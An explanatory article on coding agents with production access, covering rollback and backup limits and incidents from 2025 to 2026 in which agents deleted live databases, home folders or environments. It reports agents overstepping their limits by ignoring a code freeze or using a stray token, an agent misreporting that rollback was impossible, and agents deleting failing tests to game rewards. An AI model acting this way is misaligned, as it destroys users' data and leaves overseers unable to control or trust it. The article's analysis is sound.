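# When coding agents with production access make errors that cannot be undone

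## How software makes mistakes recoverable, and what it cannot restore

A coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that does software work on a person's behalf. It reads code, edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next until the task is finished. Most of its mistakes, like most human programming mistakes, do little harm because programmers have spent decades building ways to undo them. Some agents can also act on production, the live system that real users and real data depend on. An error there may delete customer records or send out messages, and the usual methods may not be able to undo it. Engineers had worked out most of what these methods can and cannot undo before coding agents existed.

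### Five protections and what they assume

The most familiar protection is version control. A version control system (today nearly always Git) keeps every saved version of a project's files, so a programmer who breaks something on Tuesday can get Monday's text back exactly. This protects very well against bad edits, provided that what broke was in those files and somebody had saved a good version. Much of what a business cares about, such as customer accounts, orders and uploaded photographs, is kept in databases and storage services instead, and Git normally has no copy of it.

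A staging environment catches mistakes earlier by letting a team try changes on a copy of the live system first. It protects against any fault that shows up on the copy, so it relies on the copy behaving like the live system. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes two occasions when it didn't. In one, a change passed every test and then caused errors in production. Each service in the test environment ran on a single server, while production used many servers and updated them a few at a time. Old and new versions therefore had to work together for a while in production, which the tests had never checked. On the other occasion, the test environment had several servers, but the team updated them all at once to save time and missed the same kind of fault.

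Since some faults will get past staging, many teams release gradually. They send a small share of users to the new version, compare its error rate with the old one's, and widen the release only if the two are similar. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it to everyone would make 20% of all requests fail, while releasing it to 5% of traffic limits the failures to 1% (0.20 × 0.05) and lets engineers withdraw it before most users encounter it. This assumes that someone is measuring what goes wrong and that the damage stays within the 5%. Google warns that the two groups may share components, so a bad release can hurt both. If they share a database, for example, a version that serves 5% of users can still overwrite everyone's rows.

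Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded state. In practice, this usually means reinstalling the previous version of the code after a bad release, which assumes that the old code can handle whatever the new code has left behind. At Amazon, the most common obstacle is a change in how programs write or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them after a rollback. Amazon therefore splits the change into two releases. After the first, every server can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, usually a few days later, makes the servers write the new format. Engineers can roll back either release by itself, but once the new format is in use, they can't return to the version that preceded both.

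The web essay *You can't have a rollback button* is blunter. It argues that a running web application has no versions to go back to, only a current state, which includes the databases, caches and browsers that the code has touched. In its example, a few lines of Python, a faulty release puts the letter x into a cache (a store of recently used values) where the program expects a number. Reinstalling the old code doesn't help, because it reads the x and crashes too. The program runs again only with new code written to replace the bad value. The essay conflicts less with Amazon's practice than it seems to, since Amazon can roll back safely only because its engineers design and test each release for that purpose beforehand. The essay rules out a button that works for releases nobody prepared. It also argues that developers who believe they can quickly reverse a mistake tend to take more foolish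 risks.

Finally, backups are copies of the data itself. A second database that constantly synchronises with the first is not a backup because, as Google's *Data Integrity* explains, it receives the mistaken deletion too, probably before anyone can step in. Google relies first on soft deletion, which takes effect only after a waiting period in which someone can cancel it, and then on backups. A backup has to be older than the damage, and among 19 data recoveries that Google studied, the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that nobody discovered for weeks or months. The backup also has to survive whatever destroyed the original. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the hosting company Railway, warns customers that wiping a storage volume deletes all of that volume's backups. The backup also has to load, which people can confirm only by trying to restore it.

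### Code comes back, state may not

Most of these limits arise from the difference between code, which is the text of the program, and state, which is everything the program has recorded while running. For example, an online shop keeps a table of customers, with a column for delivery notes such as "leave with the neighbour". A developer believes that nothing uses the column any more. At 14:00 a release removes the code that reads the column and drops the column from the database, and at 14:20 the drivers start to complain.

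Reverting the code takes a minute, but it temporarily makes things worse because the old code fails when it queries a column that no longer exists. Adding the column back stops the errors but leaves it empty for every customer. The notes it held exist only in a backup, if there is one.

Suppose the last backup dates from 02:00 and takes three hours to load. The shop loses any notes customers typed in during the twelve hours before the release. Engineers call the amount of recent data lost the recovery point. The recovery time is how long the service is down, in this case the three hours the drivers go without notes. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines a planning version of each term, called an objective. The recovery time objective is the longest a resource can stay unavailable before the effect on everything that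 depends on it becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the moment before the outage to which the organisation can recover its data. Actual figures may differ from the planned ones, and Railway advises its customers to rehearse a restore and write down how long it took and how old the copy was.

Improving the two quantities conflicts with other things a team wants. In Google's illustrative figures, a change may reach a second database within seconds, while exporting a snapshot of the database may take 40 minutes and a full backup of the file system beneath it may take hours. Restoring from a more recent copy loses less data, but the most recent copy is also the most likely to contain the error already. Loading the 02:00 backup over the shop's live database would restore the notes but erase twelve hours of orders, so the engineers have to load it into a separate database and copy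 one column across.

Point-in-time recovery eases much of this. The database logs every change, so engineers can rebuild it as it stood at a chosen moment, in this case 13:59. On Railway, the rebuilt database appears beside the original, which keeps serving customers. However, somebody must have switched the feature on beforehand, because engineers can only go back as far as the first full copy made after that. The easiest protection would have been to split the change, as Amazon does, by first releasing code that no longer reads the column, then dropping the column some weeks later if nobody has complained.

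### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The shop owns its database, but many actions affect things that the person acting does not control. Engineers divide such actions into three kinds.

Editing a file under version control is reversible, because whoever made the edit can fully restore the earlier version. Charging a customer's card by mistake is compensable, because a refund returns the money, though the charge and the refund both remain on the customer's statement. Emailing staff salaries to the wrong mailing list is irreversible, because once people have read the email, the sender cannot restore the earlier state and has no acceptable way to make up for the harm.

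*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, gives formal versions of these definitions. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ is equivalent to doing nothing. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state, and irreversible if no such action exists or its cost is prohibitive. The first definition is exact, but the other two depend on what counts as "acceptable" and "prohibitive", which somebody has to decide for each business.

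People classify these actions differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, counts a mistaken notification as compensable, since a cancellation can follow it, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible. This nearly swaps the classes of the email and the card payment. Both classifications are defensible, because the class depends on what the message contained and what the payment was for. It also depends on preparation. Dropping the shop's column is reversible if the team took a snapshot just beforehand, but irreversible if it has no copy.

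A compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives, as noted in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which divides agents' actions into five finer classes. For example, a wrongful charge may cause someone's rent payment to bounce before the charge is refunded. The compensation can also fail. *Compensating Action*, part of Enterprise Integration Patterns, an online catalogue of software designs, gives the example of a bank that credits the wrong account. The bank can reverse the entry, but not if the account holder has already withdrawn the money, and banks end up writing off some of these sums.

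*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguishes "protected" actions, which a database must be able to undo, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo, such as those on cash dispensers and airplane wings. In Gray's scheme, a system groups its actions into a transaction, which either happens completely or has no effect. Once a transaction is final, only a further, compensating transaction can correct it, as when an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) extends this idea to long jobs by running each one as a series of small transactions. If the job stops halfway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done. Current advice, such as Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, is to mark the irreversible steps in advance and run them only after every critical check has passed.

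### GitLab in 2017 and Knight Capital in 2012

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. On 31 January 2017, its standby database had fallen behind the main one, and engineers set out to rebuild the standby, which meant emptying its data directory first. At about 23:30 UTC, one of them ran the deletion on the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but around 300 GB had already been deleted.

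GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why several ways of recovering the database were unavailable. The standby was no use because the engineers had already emptied it. There were no daily database exports because the export program was a version too old for the database and stopped with an error on every run. The receiving mail server rejected the emails that should have reported these errors. The cloud provider offered disk snapshots, but the team had not enabled them for the database servers because it assumed the other methods were enough. GitLab recovered using a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier to put fresh data into staging for a load test. The next most recent snapshot was almost 24 hours old.

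GitLab lost about six hours of data and took about 18 hours to recover, mostly because it had to copy data off the slow disks it used for staging to save money. The company estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. Customers' code survived because it was stored separately. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups, so a backup that everyone relied on could be missing without anyone knowing.

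At Knight Capital, the failure was in rollback. Knight was an American stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, it set out to install new order-handling code on eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician missed one of them and that Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, without retesting the function.

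On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which bought and sold without stopping. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While staff searched for the cause, they tried a rollback, uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The rollback succeeded in returning those servers to their earlier state, but in that state they also ran Power Peg when orders arrived with the setting switched on, as orders continued to do.

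No version of the code could have reversed the trades either, because each involved another party. They left Knight unintentionally holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. The trades were compensable in principle, since a firm can close such positions with further trades, but doing so cost Knight more than $460 million, which few people would call acceptable.

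Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had dealt with that specific problem but had not considered whether its other systems might also send erroneous orders.

### How a coding agent comes to hold production credentials

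The people in both cases could do such damage because they had production access, meaning credentials or permissions that let them change the live system directly. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. Developers often keep credentials in a settings file inside the project folder, or stay logged in to their cloud provider's command-line tools. A coding agent that a developer starts on the same machine usually runs with that developer's permissions. Unless something confines it, the agent can read the file and use the login, even if nobody intended it to.

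In other cases, the team gives the agent access deliberately. It may issue a token so that the agent can deploy its own code or investigate a fault in the live database, or the team may build on a platform that sells the agent and the hosted database as one product. The token may well permit more than the task needs, since a broad permission takes less effort to set up than a narrow one.

Before a coding agent touches a live system, someone has to tell it what to do. A specification is a written statement of what the software or the agent should and should not do. People who write specifications for coding agents commonly draw four lessons from the work.

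1. Write down what is required and also what is forbidden. An agent with no instruction beyond "tidy up the customers table" has to guess whether the delivery notes are clutter.
2. Have the agent ask when the intent is unclear. If a request allows two readings, the agent should put the question to a person before it picks one.
3. Review a plan before it runs. The agent lists the steps it proposes to take, and a person approves or corrects the list while nothing has changed yet.
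4. After each failure, add the requirement that was missing. When an agent does something unwanted that no instruction ruled out, its user writes the instruction that would have ruled it out, and the specification improves with use.

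## Cases in which coding agents deleted live data

Since the summer of 2025, coding agents have deleted several people's live data despite instructions of this kind. Others lost data without having given any relevant instructions. Most public knowledge of these cases comes from either the person who lost the data or a company that supplied the agent or the database. Both have a reason to defend their own conduct, and in one case they disagree about whether recent backups existed.

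### Replit and the code freeze, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business, was trying out the AI agent from Replit, a platform on which people build and run applications largely by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze", during which nothing on the live system should have changed, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune reports, based on Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent ran commands during the freeze that deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

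The freeze was a written rule, which the agent could fail to follow, rather than a limit enforced by the surrounding system. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, more or less conceded this when he wrote on X that an agent in development had deleted data from production, which "should never be possible". Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. With that separation, an agent that disregarded a freeze would have damaged only test data. Masad also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting the live code at risk.

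The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Fortune says he did so manually, so it is unclear whether Replit's rollback feature restored it. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. A user who believed the answer could easily have given up on the database, making a recoverable deletion permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he now knows about such systems.

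### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that a coding agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The agent was Kiro, which Amazon makes, uses and sells. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the "environment", roughly the servers and settings on which the system runs, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Rebuilding an environment is a normal way to clear a fault in a test copy, but on a live service it leaves customers without the system until the rebuild is finished.

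The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but in this case the engineers did not need it. A senior AWS employee described at least two such outages, including one involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

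Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It also says computing, storage and databases kept running and no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user changes that setting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

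Calling Kiro's involvement a "coincidence" is more plausible than it sounds. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro. If most engineers use an agent every week, agents will be present at many incidents they did not cause. That argument is weaker here because, in the Financial Times account, Kiro itself chose deletion as the remedy. Amazon's public reply calls the interruption brief but does not address Kiro's choice or the 13-hour figure.

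The two accounts agree that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and differ mainly over what to call the cause. Amazon is surely right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. The real disagreement is over whether a person would have done so, and neither account offers evidence on that. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which The Decoder thinks fits poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error. That criticism seems unfair, since companies also tighten access after purely human mistakes.

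Neither account mentions any loss of customer data. The incident was separate from the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, to run an agent on a routine task in its staging environment. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder published a long account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

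According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the hosting company Railway stores a database. This required an API token, a key that authorizes one program to send commands to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request naming the volume, and Railway's system deleted it in nine seconds, along with the production database it held, without requiring confirmation.

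PocketOS had written rules for the agent, some from Cursor and some that the company had added to the project. One apparently prohibited guessing, in capitals and with an expletive. Another prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. (A destructive action is one that deletes or overwrites data or running systems, whether or not they can be recovered.) Crane holds that the agent broke every rule it had, but deleting a volume is not a git command, so the git rule does not literally cover it. A sensible engineer would see that a ban on rewriting a project's history applies all the more to erasing its customers' data, but the rule that Crane cites as a safeguard did not mention this.

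Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could load was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, though the payment company kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

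On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days.

Railway's account contradicts Crane's in places (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane concluded that the only backups were on the deleted volume. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any, and that the customer's own backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, because the old API route deleted them along with the volume. That explanation is hard to follow, since deleting the backups sounds like more than a display fault. Crane also wrote that nobody could restrict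 a Railway token. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a single environment of a single project, but admits that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Crane was therefore probably wrong about the options Railway offered but right about the access a customer would end up granting. Within days, Railway changed the API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did.

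### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. Programmers use the coding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through OpenAI's agent Codex, and within days some reported that it had deleted their files.

The investor Matt Shumer was among the first people affected. *Incident 1671*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, dates the loss to 10 July. Shumer had Codex running a cleanup task in Ultra, a high-autonomy mode in which an agent can hand work to sub-agents. A sub-agent assigned to review mishandled HOME, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) that holds the location of the user's personal folder. The sub-agent then ran `rm -rf` on that folder. This command deletes a folder and everything inside it without using the Trash. Shumer stopped the process, but by his account it had already deleted almost all the files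 on his Mac.

Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. He had asked for seed data, invented data for trying out a program, to use on his own machine. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup, which emptied the table of users and every table that depended on it. The cleanup would have been harmless on a test database, but the setting that should have held the test database's address held the live one's. A screenshot in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* shows the agent's report that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". The AI Incident Database's entries record no recovery for Lemos or Shumer. Another user named by eWeek, Kudish, recovered from backups.

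Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, wrote that the company had investigated a handful of reports of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly occurred when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox, which confines the agent to a closed-off area, and without auto review, which screens risky commands. The model would try to point HOME at a temporary folder and then, by what Sottiaux called an honest mistake, delete the real home folder instead.

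An agent can easily make this mistake. It might set HOME to a scratch folder in one terminal session, run some tests there, and then clean up by deleting whatever HOME refers to. If it cleans up in a new session, HOME will have its usual value again, and the command will delete the user's documents instead. Other agents have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* also attributes the loss to a collision between variables.

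Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's case well but Lemos's badly. Lemos was also using full access, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, but his account did not involve HOME. The command did what a test cleanup normally does, but it went to the wrong address.

OpenAI's remedies mostly address the HOME problem. In July it promised to revise the model's standing instructions, steer users towards safer permission settings, add safeguards and publish a post-mortem, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI then told Codex not to reuse system environment variables, strengthened the automated checks on high-risk deletion commands, and gave the model further safety training against destructive behaviour. The instruction is another written rule,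 while the automated checks come closest to an enforced limit. Such a check probably would not have stopped Lemos's loss, because a test suite that empties its own database does not look unusual.

A user of the later GPT-6 Sol reported on Codex's public issue tracker that the agent wrecked a server it should only have restarted, at a cost of more than $10,000 (lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*).

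### Two more databases and a television series

In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the live system of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the owner, alexeyondata, describes the incident. The owner was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. After a change of computer, the state file was missing, so Terraform began to create duplicates of infrastructure that already existed. The owner told the agent to delete only the duplicates and meanwhile gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which restored the old state file, and then ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in that file. The command deleted the real database, with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic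 snapshots.

The owner had seen the agent announce the command and let it proceed, because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove what it had created. Earlier, the agent had advised keeping the new project's infrastructure separate from the courses, but the owner overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

A similar mix-up occurred in late July, when Claude Opus 5 wiped a database on the hosting service Supabase. The main account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), is in Russian and draws on the developer's Reddit post. While reworking some pages of a website, the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix the database's structure on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. One Prisma command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable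 one that Prisma empties and rebuilds to make a comparison. The agent gave the live database's address instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two were not recreated because the files it used to rebuild the structure were outdated and did not include them. Within minutes the agent stopped and reported what it had done. The site was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of its content from backups and other sources, but it needed an unplanned rebuild.

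In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, five weeks before its premiere, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to its server. The agent may have had nothing to do with the loss. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, pointed out that the sources were unnamed, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the agent's role as disputed on the first day of coverage. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, presented the story as fact, although the subheading gave the broadcaster's denial.

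According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the series again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. TV4 is reporting on its own supplier, but it probably wouldn't invent such an unflattering explanation.

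A count of such cases based on the news in mid-October would have included the television series. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells software for controlling what agents can do with data, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Even a perfect count would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many times agents had the same access and did no harm.

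### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Much of the press coverage quoted what the agents wrote after the deletions. The Replit agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which Crane presents as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The agent's explanation is a poor record of why it deleted the data. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a language model produces text that fits its training and the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked for an explanation, the conversation presumably contained the rules, the deletion and a question that implied wrongdoing. An apology that admits to breaking each rule is a likely reply, whatever led to the deletion. Models also tend to tell users what they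 seem to want to hear. Unless the agent wrote down its reasons at the time, it can later consult only the transcript that everyone else can read.

The agents' confessions contain reasons to doubt them. The PocketOS agent cited the rule about git commands, which did not literally apply. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which may well be true, but nothing else in Crane's account confirms it. The Replit agent told Lemkin that rollback would not work after its deletion, and its account of its own panic deserves no more trust than that claim.

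Some of what an agent writes after an accident is much better evidence, because other people can check it. A log can show which command ran and what it ran on, though it can't confirm an agent's claim that it panicked. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, and the user showed Claude the log. Claude's reply, quoted in Willison (2025), identified the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory, so anyone who knows the notation can see that the command would delete everything there. Crane's post likewise includes the request that the agent sent to Railway.

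If the PocketOS agent recognised the production volume and deleted it despite the rules, the remedy might be better training or a model that follows instructions more reliably. If it mistook the volume for a staging copy, a stricter rule against deleting production data would not have helped, because the agent would not have applied it to that volume. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the loss in either case.

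### Losses that turned out not to be permanent

Lemkin, Crane and the owner of DataTalks.Club all had good reason to believe that their data was gone, but all three got it back. The agent had told Lemkin that rollback was impossible. Crane's dashboard showed no backups, and the hosting company could not say whether the data was recoverable. At DataTalks.Club, the AWS event log listed a backup from that morning, but the owner could not open it. To get a quicker reply, the owner upgraded to a more expensive support plan in the middle of the night, which added about 10% to the bill. AWS support then found a snapshot that was invisible to the customer and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The recovered data included a table with 1,943,200 rows.

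Crane and the owner of DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from copies they had not arranged. Railway says it keeps its disaster backups for events such as hardware failure and the loss of a data centre, not for customers who delete the wrong thing. These deletions were not strictly reversible, because the customers could not restore the data themselves and had to ask for help and wait.

Asking Railway to recover deleted data does not always work. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same API call on the wrong volume and asked whether the company had any copy (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). Nothing in the post suggests that an agent was involved. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. But if Railway keeps off-site backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab says, it may well have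 had a copy of this volume too. Perhaps the employee did not know about those backups, or perhaps Railway attempts such a recovery only in exceptional cases, and PocketOS's case attracted exceptional attention.

After Railway published its account, a customer who had deleted a database's contents but not its volume asked for the same treatment (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Those who replied said that this was a completely different scenario and that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had their own backups.

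Recovery also came too late to prevent some of the harm. Railway did not return PocketOS's reservations until after the Saturday when the rental firms needed them.

### Sorting the causes

Four causes recur in these cases, usually in combination: the agent had been given no rule that covered the action, it did not follow a relevant rule it had been given, it acted on the wrong object, or it had more permission than the task needed.

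The Replit case is the only clear example of an agent breaking a rule that applied to its actions. The PocketOS case is a partial example, because the rule against guessing was relevant but vague. Published accounts of the Kiro, Lemos and Supabase cases mention no instruction that prohibited what the agent did.

Acting on the wrong object is more common. Agents deleted Shumer's home folder instead of a temporary one, Lemos's live database instead of a test database, and the Supabase database instead of a disposable copy. At DataTalks.Club, the state file listed the real infrastructure as well as the duplicates. PocketOS is another example if the agent's explanation is correct. In each of these cases, the command would have been harmless, even good practice, on the intended target. eWeek reports that OpenAI had also disclosed, before releasing GPT-5.6, that an agent could not find three virtual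 machines it had permission to remove and removed three others instead. Written prohibitions do little to prevent such errors, because an agent that accepts that it must not delete production data can still delete it if nothing indicates, at the point of action, that the data is production data.

In every case the agent had excess permission, but this is less informative than it looks, because an agent without permission to delete something cannot delete it and so never appears in a list of deletions. The list also omits occasions when an agent read a rule, stopped and asked, since nothing was deleted. Removing a permission would have prevented each loss, but these cases cannot be used to estimate how often written rules fail.

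| Case | Task and instructions | What the agent did | What was lost | Recovery | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application; freeze in force, no action without approval | Deleted the live database | Data on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Data recovered "manually"; time not reported | Rule not followed; excess permission |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Making changes to an AWS service; no relevant rule reported | Deleted and recreated the environment, according to the Financial Times; Amazon blames a misconfigured role | Use of one service in one region; no data loss reported | Service back after a reported 13 hours | Excess permission; no rule reported |
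| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Removing duplicate infrastructure only | Ran `terraform destroy` with the old state file in place | All live infrastructure and 2.5 years of coursework | Database restored after 24 hours from a snapshot the owner could not see | Wrong object; excess permission |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging; rules against guessing and destructive git commands | Deleted the production volume with a token it had found | Three months of reservations and sign-ups | Apparently all, after about two days | Rule partly applicable and not followed; probably wrong object; excess permission |
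| GPT-5.6 Sol (Shumer), July 2026 | Cleanup task in full-access mode | Deleted the home folder | Almost all files on a Mac | None reported | Wrong object; excess permission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Lemos), July 2026 | Creating seed data for local testing | Ran a test cleanup on the live database | Contents of the production database | None reported | Wrong object; no rule reported; excess permission |
| Supabase project, July 2026 | Reworking web pages, with freedom to fix the database | Gave Prisma the live database as a disposable one | Contents of 22 tables | Most of it recoverable from backups and other sources; time not reported | Wrong object; no rule reported; excess permission |
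| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Editing a television series | Nothing, according to TV4 | The finished edit | Raw footage intact; premiere moved to 2027 | Human error and a failed backup, according to TV4 |

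## The view that software is forgiving because errors can be undone, and high-stakes AI is not

On one reading of these cases, the agents made ordinary programming mistakes, but on production systems, where the mistakes could not be undone. Programmers make many mistakes every day, and software improves anyway, because most errors do little harm and reveal what needs fixing. If an agent's good record in ordinary programming depends partly on being able to undo errors, that record is poor evidence of how the agent will perform where errors are permanent. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have made much the same argument about systems far more powerful than today's coding agents.

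### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. For the situation to count as low-stakes, AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training or take control of resources from people before retraining changes their behaviour.

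Under these conditions, developers don't have to foresee every tricky case. Suppose an agent that learned on small websites starts working on accounting software. It does badly at first, then adapts as its developers train it on the new mistakes. The total harm is small because each mistake does little harm. A mismatch between the cases a system trained on and the cases it meets later, known as distributional shift, is normally a serious concern in machine learning, but retraining can correct it when the stakes are low.

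Retraining can't fix a bad objective, the measure of success that training tries to improve. If an agent is rewarded whenever all the tests pass, it may learn to delete the tests that fail. Earlier models sometimes did this, according to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. Further training on the same objective only makes the agent better at it. Christiano therefore regards finding a good objective as the main difficulty that remains when stakes are low. He proposed the low-stakes setting as a research problem to be studied separately from preventing catastrophes, and did not claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

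### What the bound requires

Christiano also gives the idea a mathematical form. The aim is for the system to achieve a total value that falls short of a perfectly aligned system's by no more than roughly ρk√T, where:

- ρ (rho) is the largest loss that one decision can cause, assuming that the system behaves ideally afterwards.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. After a mistake, the system makes up to k more decisions before it has learned from it.
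- T is the total number of decisions.

The argument for this bound first splits the shortfall into losses from individual decisions. Suppose an aligned system would produce 100 units of value. The real system's first decision loses 3 units even if it behaves ideally afterwards, its second loses none, and its third loses 2. It finishes with 95 units, a shortfall equal to the sum of those losses. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of choosing y at step t and behaving ideally from then on. If the aligned system would choose y*_t and the real one chooses y_t, the shortfall is the sum of U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t) over all steps. Developers can therefore reduce the shortfall by reducing the loss from individual decisions.

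The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples to reduce its error. For some problems, the accumulated loss provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. Making four times as many decisions then doubles the limit on total loss and halves the limit on average loss per decision.

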